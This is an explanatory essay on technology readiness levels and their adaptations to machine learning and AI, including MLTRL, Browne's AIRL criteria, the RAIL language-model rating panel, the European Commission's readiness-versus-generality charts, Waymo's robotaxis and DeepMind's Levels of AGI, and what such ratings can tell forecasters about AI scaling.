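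| Product | Level of key technologies at launch | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAT, an anti-tank munition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

This probably overstates how well the ratings predict outcomes. Both failures were military and both successes were commercial, and GAO had chosen the companies because they were known for developing products well. Managers also gave the ratings after the programmes had begun, when many already knew how things had gone. The Comanche also had changes of scope, funding and pace that were unrelated to immature technology.

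Still, a plausible reason for the pattern is that engineers who discover a problem in the laboratory can try something else, whereas those who discover it in a product may have to redesign everything around it. Industry experts told GAO that solving technology problems before product development starts saves ten times as much as fixing them later. The study supports treating a low level as a warning, but four products are too few to calculate how much a rise from level 5 to 6 reduces the risk.

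### What a level leaves out

The steps between levels vary in size. Mankins expected TRL 4 and TRL 5 each to cost several times as much as the level before, and TRL 8 is typically the most expensive. A project that has gone from TRL 1 to TRL 5 has therefore done much less than half the work, and an average of several projects' levels doesn't mean very much.

A technology's level also doesn't show how hard the next one will be to reach. Ford began work on voice-activated car controls in 1983, and the technology stayed at levels 3 to 5 for about ten years. By 1995 it had reached level 8, partly because processors had become fast enough and memory cheap enough. An assessor in 1990 could have rated it correctly without knowing that it would reach level 8 within five years, while another technology at the same level might never have advanced.

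Nor does readiness make a technology worth having. Ford's Jaguar team rejected a night vision system at TRL 8 because it cost too much.

Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, describe ratings by expert panels as slow, costly and inconsistent from one rater to another. Much of the inconsistency probably comes from words like "relevant". One assessor might consider a mock pharmacy realistic enough and give a prototype a 6, while another might consider it a laboratory and give the same prototype a 4.

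### Why learning systems fit badly

If a rocket valve opens at −100°C on a test stand, engineers can be fairly confident that an identical valve will open at −100°C in flight. The scale depends on success under realistic conditions being good evidence of success under similar ones, but with machine learning it is much harder to tell which conditions are similar.

A learning system's behaviour depends on its training data. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, give the example of a drone whose vision system has learned only from summer images. It could pass a field demonstration in July, reach TRL 7, and then fail in the snow. They point out that mechanical systems usually fail in predictable, repeatable ways, whereas an AI system's failures depend on context, and its developers often can't tell the conditions in which it will stop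 working reliably.

Outputs can vary too, so one good answer does not guarantee a second. Even if every trial is independent and comes from the right conditions, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. The scale sets no minimum number of trials, and a single successful demonstration can be enough for level 7. That is reasonable for a rover, but a pharmacy would learn very little from one demonstration about how often a model misreads a dose.

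A machine learning system that worked last year may not work now, even if nobody has touched it, because its inputs have changed. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a recycling app in which a model identifies a piece of rubbish and the user helps to sort it. If the model gets slightly worse, the user's input can hide the decline for a long time, until an unusual image makes the whole app fail. Users can also change the inputs themselves. Doctors who have software for examining brain tissue might start giving it only the slides they find difficult, which are unlike the ones it was trained on.

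Some ordinary software also has these problems. But a programmer can usually change one function without affecting the rest, whereas retraining a network to fix one error may alter its behaviour anywhere. So the rule that an upgraded system must go through the readiness levels again is more important for learning systems, though companies that frequently update them have more reason to ignore it.

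### Levels for machine learning

Lavin and colleagues, who include engineers from NASA and several technology companies, turned the scale into a development process. Their machine learning technology readiness levels (MLTRL) run from 0 to 9, with a review before a project can leave each level. The kind of data and the reviewers' questions change from level to level.

| Level | Data | What the reviewers examine |
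|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | None required | Whether the mathematics is valid and the idea is new or useful |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | A small real or synthetic sample | The rigour of the first experiments |
| 2. Proof of principle | Public benchmarks or simulations | Whether reproducible results support the earlier claims |
| 3. System development | Similar data, with some set aside for tests | Software design and version control |
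| 4. Proof of concept | Real data from the intended use | Practical value, privacy and security |
| 5. Capability | The same data, with more people using it | Whether researchers and product staff agree on requirements |
| 6. Application development | New sources and deliberately misleading inputs | Code quality and compliance with the law |
| 7. Integration | A fixed "golden" set for comparing versions | Data pipelines, tests and ethics |
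| 8. Flight-ready | Live data, often in trial runs | Every technical and product requirement |
| 9. Deployment | Continuous logs of inputs and outputs | Signs of decline, at regular intervals |

MLTRL's level numbers don't match NASA's exactly. Vasquez and colleagues treat MLTRL 4 as equivalent to TRL 5 because both require tests on realistic data, and most of the lower levels are also one step apart. But *Enum TechnologyReadinessLevel*, part of a software package from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists the two scales side by side with matching numbers, so a team that reports "level 4" should say which scale it is using.

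Each project has a TRL Card, a short document that records its level, data, assumptions and known weaknesses. The sample card is for a level 4 tool that sorts images of brain tissue. According to the card, the tool is more than 97% accurate on the five main types of brain cancer, but the images must come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, and a new image source would require retraining the whole model.

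The biggest departure from NASA's scale is that projects are supposed to go backwards. Lavin and colleagues call these moves switchbacks and describe three kinds. In a discovery switchback, a team finds a technical gap and returns part of the system to an earlier level. In a review switchback, the reviewers send it back, often because priorities or budgets have changed. The process itself includes embedded switchbacks, such as a route from level 9 to level 4 for improving a deployed product. Any change to a component in a deployed system sends the component back to level 7 or lower. A component that goes back has to pass the reviews again, which is more demanding than training the model on more data.

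#### From cats' eyes to meteor showers

One of their examples is a NASA project that uses hundreds of security cameras to watch for meteors. Scientists used to collect the cameras' hard disks and check by hand which streaks of light were meteors. In 2017 a team at the Frontier Development Lab, an AI programme for NASA and the European Space Agency, set out to automate the work.

At level 1 the team studied what the cameras pick up at night besides meteors, including satellites, the tail lights of planes and the eyes of cats looking into them. At levels 2 and 3 it built a rough version of the whole system to get comments early, then improved the parts. The level 4 review brought in astronomers, engineers and product managers, who helped the team deal with some kinds of object being much rarer in the data than others. At level 5 it made a website where anyone could see the previous night's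 meteors and check the model's decisions. At level 6 it used visitors' feedback to make the model more robust, and level 7 was mostly the awkward job of connecting the model to older software from other organisations.

At level 8, the team tried a method for learning from ten years of unlabelled recordings, and test scores rose slightly. It sent the method back to level 7 for the next release so that the rest of the system could go ahead without it. Since deployment, the team has had to watch for smoke, changes in cloud patterns and, in Australia and New Zealand, fireflies that the model misclassifies as meteors.

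The camera network has grown sixfold and detected ten new meteor showers. It is unclear how much the levels contributed to this, since nobody ran a similar project without them, and one of the paper's authors works at the lab. But the example shows how the process handles a promising but unfinished improvement, something the original scale leaves to the manager's judgement.

Few companies work this way. According to Lavin and colleagues, companies usually take a pretrained model, train it a little more on their own data and release it, which skips levels 5 to 7. They wrote this before ChatGPT, and language models have since made the shortcut much easier. They also admit that the full process is excessive for simple uses.

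### How a system at level 9 can score 1

Lavin and colleagues' framework mainly helps developers build a system well. A military buyer also has to consider that a system someone else built well may be wrong for the job. *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) proposes an AI readiness level (AIRL) for national security. A system must meet a minimum standard on each of five criteria before it can advance.

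| Criterion | What the buyer has to establish | Why it is hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The system pursues its commanders' goals within legal and ethical limits | People disagree about how much is enough, and no test covers every situation |
| Justified confidence | Test results support trusting it, including under stress | It may take thousands of trials |
| Governance | Somebody is responsible for it, monitors it and can shut it off | An organisation can have all the paperwork and little real oversight |
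| Data readiness | The training and test data match the mission | Data from real combat are scarce |
| Human readiness | Operators know how to use it and when to doubt it | They need a nearly finished system to practise on |

Vasquez and colleagues report that in Browne's case studies, commercially mature systems at TRL 9 could score as low as AIRL 1. This is possible because the two ratings measure different things. A chatbot may work well for millions of customers even though nobody has checked whether it follows military rules, tested it on intelligence reports or trained an analyst to spot its mistakes. The systems in the 2024 paper were hypothetical, so the result illustrates how strict the criteria are but doesn't measure how many real products would score as low.

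The human criterion has its own scale of nine "human readiness levels." *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) adapts these existing levels so that a project needs both a technical and a social result to pass each one. To pass level 1 in the paper's example, the developers of a model that ranks repair jobs must identify the maintenance records it will read and study how engineers and managers interpret those records now.

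The weak point of Browne's framework is deciding where to set the minimum standards. Browne and Bailey would reject a system that invents facts in 10% of its answers, but whether a 5% error rate is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a weapon or only gives advice. This is sensible, but it means two assessors can apply the same criteria and reach different ratings, which was already a problem with TRLs. Browne and Bailey also limit the framework to narrow systems under human supervision and exclude general AI.

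### Letting language models give the ratings

Vasquez and colleagues at Mexico's Instituto Politécnico Nacional tried to make ratings cheaper and more consistent with RAIL, a program from August 2026 that uses language models to rate a project from a written description. They also call their scale AIRL, but it is a different scale, with nine levels that closely follow the original TRLs.

One language model, the evidence agent, finds the most realistic setting in which the technology has worked and proposes a level. Six others each look for explicit signs of one kind of problem: a vague specification, missing data, poor data, unclear legal rights to the data, missing expert knowledge or a poorly tested algorithm. Each sets a cap of 4 or 6 if it finds a problem, depending on how serious it is, and 9 if it doesn't. An ordinary program then calculates

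level = min(e, c₁, …, c₆, r)

where e is the evidence agent's proposal, c₁ to c₆ are the caps, and r is 7 for an uncertified system in a regulated field and 9 otherwise. If the evidence supports level 7 but the legal agent sets a cap of 4, the answer is 4. Finally, a "chief" language model reviews everything and may lower the rating but not raise it.

The researchers tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses, mostly in robotics and computer vision, using the model Qwen3-32B. The team compared the full panel with three simpler versions in which the same model gave a rating in a single step.

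| Scale and method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRL, one model | 4.7 | 4 to 6 |
| The European Commission's AI version of TRL, one model | 6.2 | 4 to 7 |
| RAIL's scale, one model | 4.7 | 3 to 5 |
| RAIL's scale, full panel | 4.5 | 3 to 5 |

The second version's ratings look far too high. It put six of the ten theses at level 7, including one whose algorithm had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. The model identified this as weak evidence but still gave the high rating. The panel is better protected against this error because no agent can override another's cap. In a thesis on detecting tomatoes, the data-quality agent lowered the rating from 5 to 4 after finding an acknowledgment that the validation data were unbalanced, which the single model had missed.

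But only two of the full panel's ten ratings differed from those of a single model using the same scale, each by one level, and the panel took six times as long. No human experts had rated the theses, so nobody knows which ratings were right. Vasquez and colleagues also describe an earlier system by Betancourt and colleagues that was better tested, because its ratings were compared with experts'. It used fine-tuned language models to rate eight real prototypes on the original scale, and it matched the experts exactly on four and came within one level on three more.

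RAIL also has a flaw that a larger test of the same kind wouldn't reveal. It lowers a rating only when the description mentions a problem. The tomato thesis lost a level for disclosing a problem with its data. If funders used RAIL to choose projects, applicants would soon learn to leave such problems out.

### The same upgrade under each scheme

Other groups have made readiness scales for clinical AI, whole companies and prompts. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) proposes nine levels for prompts, with minimum scores so that good results elsewhere can't make up for a serious weakness. Most of these scales extend the original in similar ways, so comparing the three main schemes on a single case is more useful than describing every scale.

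Suppose hundreds of pharmacies have used the prescription reader for a year, and its maker replaces the model with a newer one that scores higher on every benchmark. Under the original scale, the assessor has to decide at which level the new version starts again. Lavin and colleagues would send it back to level 7 or lower, where the maker would compare both versions on the golden data set and then run the new one on live prescriptions before pharmacists relied on it. These tests would catch a model that was better on average but worse at reading decimal points, for example.

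Browne and colleagues would also ask about the pharmacists. If the old model tended to leave illegible words blank and the new one guesses, staff who have learned to look for blanks will miss its mistakes, even if it makes fewer of them. RAIL would involve no new tests. It could be used to rate the upgrade in about two minutes from the maker's description, but the rating could reflect the guessing only if the description mentioned it.

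Lavin's levels are therefore the most useful to a developer, and Browne's criteria to a buyer. RAIL might help a funder sort several hundred proposals, provided someone checks the highest-rated ones by hand.

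## Readiness against generality, and what it says about scaling

Every readiness scheme needs a stated use, and the rating depends heavily on how broad that use is. A robot that vacuums an empty floor is at level 9, but one that picks up the toys, vacuums underneath and puts them back is far below that, though a shop might sell either as a "cleaning robot".

Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, addressed this problem for the European Commission by rating each AI technology separately at several levels of generality. In 2022 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues extended the work from 12 technologies to 16. They read the shape of each chart of readiness against generality as a sign of whether the technology needs more development or a new idea, which is close to the question people argue about in the scaling debate.

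### Drawing a chart

The assessors divide a technology into levels of generality, each of which includes everything in the level before. Without that rule, separate robots for floors, windows and swimming pools could all reach readiness level 9 without bringing a company any closer to a robot that cleans a house. For each level of generality, the assessors find the most advanced existing system and rate its readiness on the nine-step scale. They choose the best system over a typical one because competitors copy digital technology quickly. Where the evidence is thin or reviewers disagree, they give a range. They then plot generality on the horizontal axis and readiness on the vertical axis.

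The 2022 chart for warehouse robots has three levels.

| Level of generality | State of the technology in 2022 | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moving goods in a site adapted for robots, usually away from people | Amazon's Kiva robots carry shelves to workers, who pick out the items | 9 |
| 2. Moving goods in an ordinary site, possibly among people | Robots map the building themselves and plan routes around obstacles | 7 to 9 |
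| 3. Handling the goods as well | Robots can stack boxes of one size, but picking mixed objects out of a bin is less mature | 5 to 8 |

If we take the top of each range, readiness goes from 9 to 9 to 8, a fairly flat curve. The curve for home cleaning robots is steep. They rate 9 for a single job such as vacuuming, 3 for jobs that involve handling household objects, such as folding laundry, and 1 for doing most of the chores.

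Martínez-Plumed and colleagues consider flat curves more promising. If a technology reaches middling readiness across a wide range of tasks, they think the remaining obstacles may be safety, usability or public expectations, and engineers may be able to keep the underlying technology. That would favour the middle version of the scaling claim. A steep drop suggests that progress requires fundamental research and probably a new AI technology, which would favour the claim's critics.

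However, the shape of the curve depends on where the assessors put the generality levels. Suppose they added a level to the home chart for robots that handle only objects they have seen before. If such a robot had a readiness of 5 or 6, the steep drop would become gradual without any robot having improved. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding levels to break up a hard problem. The warehouse curve is flat partly because warehouses allow an intermediate level where operators standardise the boxes, which nobody can do with a family's belongings.

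Events can also change the levels. Facial recognition suddenly became harder when people began wearing medical masks in March 2020, and the 2022 chart has a separate level, rated 1 to 4, for partly covered faces.

A difference of one or two levels between ratings doesn't mean much, because few people helped set them. Ten of the 16 experts who reviewed the 2020 edition worked at the Universitat Politècnica de València, as did one of its three authors.

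### How the 2022 ratings have aged

The table compares some of the 2022 ratings with the state of the technology in late 2026. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence in earlier sections and the products on sale.

| Technology and breadth | 2022 rating | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal models: tasks beyond language, with images, sound and video | 3 to 5 | People use such models every day |
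| Multimodal models: reasoning and common sense | 1 to 3 | In real use for mathematics and programming, but weaker for the physical world |
| Virtual assistants: open-ended conversation, learning a user's routines and anticipating needs | 1 to 3 | The conversation is at 9, the learning well below |
| Home robots: one kind of job with varied objects | 3 | Prototypes have tidied rooms in unfamiliar homes |
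| Home robots: most of the chores | 1 | No product |

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues listed multimodal models among the flatter curves, and the optimistic reading of their curve was right. They suspected that reasoning was limited partly by data, since examples of people planning and solving hard problems step by step are scarce and difficult to collect. Reinforcement learning later got around much of that shortage by having models generate their own attempts.

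But nearly the same ability was also on the chart for expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored facts and rules. The top level there, broad knowledge with common sense, rated 1 after a steep drop, and the accompanying text called for fundamental research. A forecaster using that chart would have expected a long wait, and one using the multimodal chart a shorter one. In the expert systems chart's defense, rule-based systems never got there, and a different technology overtook them. But somebody who wants to know when machines will have common sense doesn't much care which technology provides it.

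The assistants chart was also steep, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues thought readiness at its top level might rise quickly, because companies were investing heavily and simpler assistants were already widespread. They were right about conversation, though their forecast disregarded the shape of their own curve. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users. That shows a general assistant in real operation on a huge scale, but not that it learns a user's routines and acts before being asked, which the top level also requires.

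Few of the forecasts have dates. One exception is the forecast for drones that inspect and do simple maintenance on structures such as wind turbines. The assessors put these drones at level 7 in 2022 and expected them to reach level 9 in three to five years, or by 2027 at the latest. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that "we are still terribly bad at predicting" which capabilities and products will arrive, even in the short term.

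### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a better test than most because regulators and outsiders can count the cars and the rides. The charts use the industry's standard levels of automation, from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level of automation | 2020 rating | 2022 rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2: a person drives, or supervises the car all the time | 9 | 9 |
| 3: the car drives in some conditions, and a person takes over when asked | 8 in the text, 5 to 7 on the chart | 5 to 9, average 7 |
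| 4: the car needs no driver, within set conditions | 5 to 7 | 4 to 7, most often 5 |
| 5: the car needs no driver anywhere a competent person could drive | 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 |

By late 2026, level 4 automation had clearly reached readiness level 9. In September Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened its driverless service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state that month, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has over 1,200 cars in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The estimates for the ten metropolitan areas with a usable figure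 add up to at least 3,600 cars.

The rise from 5 to 9 overstates the progress, because the 2022 rating was probably already too low when it was published. The 2022 edition notes that Waymo had been running driverless taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix since late 2020, and calls this one of the greatest achievements in autonomous driving so far. The assessors' own rule was to rate the best system, so a public service should have earned an 8 or a 9, at least for a small area. They seem to have rated a typical system instead, and given a lot of weight to the lack of laws allowing such cars on the market.

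Law affected the level 3 rating too. In 2017 Audi presented a car that could drive itself in traffic jams, but had serious trouble selling it because no clear legal framework existed. In 2020 a United Nations body adopted rules for such systems, and Japan approved Honda's version. Readiness for that feature rose to 9, largely because governments now had rules for it. Law also affects the readiness of facial recognition in crowded public places, which varies by country. The assessors found systems in full operation in China and a few other places, while plans for similar ones in Europe and the United States faced bans and needed official approval.

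The chart also can't show most of Waymo's progress since, because a service in a few suburbs and one in 14 cities are both level 4 automation and both rate 9. The SAE levels mainly measure how much a person has to do. The 2020 edition mentions that assessors could instead use a scale based on the situations a car can handle, but it adopts the standard one. The steps on the alternative scale might be one suburb, a whole city, cities in several climates, and any road. Waymo would rate 9 on the second step and, with winter coming in Denver, may be approaching 9 on the third.

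The last step is much bigger. The operating areas that Herger lists with figures total roughly 3,900 square kilometres, about 0.04% of the United States, though a far larger share of its people live in them. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call level 5 automation somewhat ill-defined, because it differs from level 4 only in how many conditions the car can handle. If so, there will be no clear jump from level 4 to level 5, and the service area will either keep growing or stop growing.

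Even a rating of 9 doesn't make a technology a good business. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that loss may come from the division's other projects.

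### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) also puts generality on one axis, but its other axis is performance compared with people.

| Performance | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
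| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | Top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | Top 1% | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everybody | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

A general system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most non-physical tasks. In 2023 ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so its overall rating was Emerging.

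Morris and colleagues deliberately leave deployment out of their scale, which is its biggest difference from technology readiness levels (TRLs). A model that has never left the laboratory could be Superhuman on their scale and only at TRL 4. A pocket calculator is at TRL 9 and has a performance level of 0, "No AI". They left deployment out because it brings in legal and social hurdles, which confused the ratings for cars. This makes their scale more useful than TRLs for an argument about scaling, since extra compute should change what a model can do before it changes what customers do with it.

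"Levels of AGI" acknowledges that a system can perform below its ability in practice. It rates DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert in theory because it drew better than most people. In practice, DALL-E 2 may have been only Competent, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best pictures.

The weak point is breadth, which has only two levels, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this split in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and propose five levels for AI agents, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their work, finds that existing tests still miss parts of human cognition and lack robust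 comparisons with people.

This makes the models of late 2026 hard to place. On tasks that take a few hours and have checkable answers, they beat the median skilled adult in many fields. But the general column also requires learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. If the task list included learning a job over several months, "Emerging" might still be the correct rating, though it would be an odd label for a system that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

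### One model on many charts

When the Commission's assessors began, most of their charts covered different programs, such as one for translation, another for speech recognition and a third for reading handwriting. A single general model can now do all of these, and can also act as an assistant, negotiate and learn tasks from examples. When a company releases a better model, readiness may rise on half a dozen charts in the same week.

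A forecaster who counts those as six separate successes will be overconfident. The successes have one cause, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. They also share weaknesses. A model that invents facts may do so in translations, customer service and legal summaries, and an attempt to fix the problem in one of these uses might fix it in all of them or in none.

Frequent releases are also a problem because a rating based on a year of experience would apply to a model that most customers had stopped using. One solution is to rate the service as a whole, including how the company tests each new model before switching to it. A hospital or a bank could then judge whether it can rely on the service, but would learn very little about any particular model.

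General models also make it easier to choose a flattering description of the task. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that when a funder demands a particular readiness level, researchers may be tempted to solve a simplified problem in one carefully chosen setting. An AI company can do the same in its advertising, without building anything, by describing an easier task. The same model is at level 9 for drafting replies that staff check, but at a much lower level for settling complaints alone.

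### Rating present AI at three breadths

The ratings below follow the Commission's rule of looking for the best system and the rule that a system is only as ready as its weakest essential part. They are judgement calls, and another assessor could reasonably differ by a level or two.

| Task | Readiness in late 2026 | Weakest essential part |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to a specification, with a programmer reviewing it | 9 | Reliability, which the reviewer makes up for |
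| Running a software project for months | 5 to 7 | Working out what users need and judging whether the result is any good |
| Conducting research unaided | 3 to 4 | Finding a promising new approach |

The first rating is the easiest to defend, because programmers already rely on coding agents in their daily work. Spending on AI fits with this but doesn't prove it. Xinhua reports that Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue doubled from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and attributes the growth to businesses' demand for AI infrastructure and services. But the figure doesn't separate programming from other uses, and a company can rent AI chips long before it gets anything useful out of them.

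That rating of 9 depends on the reviewer. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest that a system should score about 99% on a benchmark before the result counts towards a readiness level, since the remaining failures may all fall in one kind of case. Under Toby Ord's model of reliability, present agents succeed 99% of the time only on short tasks. Without a reviewer to catch the failures, the rating would hold for small, routine changes but probably not for a day's work.

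For running whole projects, a readiness level of 5 looks more accurate than 7 if the job includes deciding what is worth building. The argument for 7 is that agents have already done real work on very large projects, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But a mathematician steered that work, the goal never changed, and a program could check every line. Most software projects have vague goals and customers who change their minds, and models have done much worse on companies' internal work than their benchmark results implied.

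The parts of research differ even more in readiness. Choosing experiments might be at technology readiness level (TRL) 5, given Claude Opus 5.5's skill at it. But models have done badly in tests of inventing a training method and answering open research questions. Coming up with ideas is at TRL 3 or 4, and so is the whole system, because it is only as ready as its least ready part.

If we restate the task as "prove a given conjecture in a form that a computer can check", the rating rises to at least 7, because models have helped to do this for famous open problems. The rating is three or four levels higher only because the task is worded differently; the model is the same. So two people may both be using the scale correctly even if one thinks AI can already do research and the other thinks it is nowhere close.

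### What a forecaster can learn from a rating

A readiness level records what people have shown to work, so we can't tell from it alone what ten times the compute would add. In the 2022 chart for speech recognition, for example, the top level of generality, understanding natural speech in any conditions and many languages, was rated 1 to 3. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expected larger datasets and models to overcome background noise and unfamiliar accents fairly soon, but thought that understanding emotions, pauses and a speaker's intentions would take much longer. Both problems had the same low rating, so the assessors could distinguish them only by using what they knew about the problems themselves.

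A series of ratings is more informative than a single rating if the task stays the same and somebody records what changed in the model. Such a series would bear on the three versions of the scaling claim in the following ways.

| Rating for a fixed task | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Rises as companies enlarge the same recipe | Supports the strict version |
| Rises as they enlarge and gradually improve the recipe | Supports the middle version |
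| Rises only after they add a new kind of training | Counts against the strict version and supports the broad one |
| Stays put through several large scale-ups | Counts against the strict version, and against the middle one if ordinary improvements didn't help either |
| Stays put while nobody scales up | Very little |

Reasoning fits the third row best. It was at readiness levels 1 to 3 in 2022 and in everyday use by 2026, but companies added reinforcement learning on long reasoning during that time. Household robots are closer to the last row, because the models that control them have been much smaller than the leading language models.

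Learning on the job is the capability whose readiness level is most likely to be stuck. Companies have scaled up several times since GPT-4, and their standard models still don't learn from months of work as an employee would. This is evidence against the strict version of the scaling hypothesis, but it would be stronger if someone had given each generation of models the same office job for several months and rated the results. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much longer contexts and better notes have helped.

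Even in a careful series, ratings can rise because of a new law or a lower price, or fall after an accident, without any change in the model. The scale also stops at 9, so once a technology reaches that level for a given task, further improvement doesn't register, as with Waymo's expansion. A forecaster might therefore do better to track the broadest task at level 9. For cars, that is the area and weather in which they drive with nobody inside. For programming agents, it could be the longest job that companies accept without checking the result.

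We also can't convert readiness levels into years. Google put BERT, an early transformer language model, into its search engine within about a year of publishing it. Waymo needed nearly six years to expand from the suburbs of Phoenix to 14 cities. Software that improves search results can spread much faster than a car that could injure someone, and AI for research may be closer to search software.

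Research also differs from taxis because a laboratory can get a lot out of a system that isn't ready. Its staff can run a thousand experiments that an agent proposed and keep the ten that worked. AI has probably already sped up research at Anthropic, even though its ability to do research unaided deserves a readiness level of 3 or 4. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up AI research only once that level reaches 9 will be several years late.
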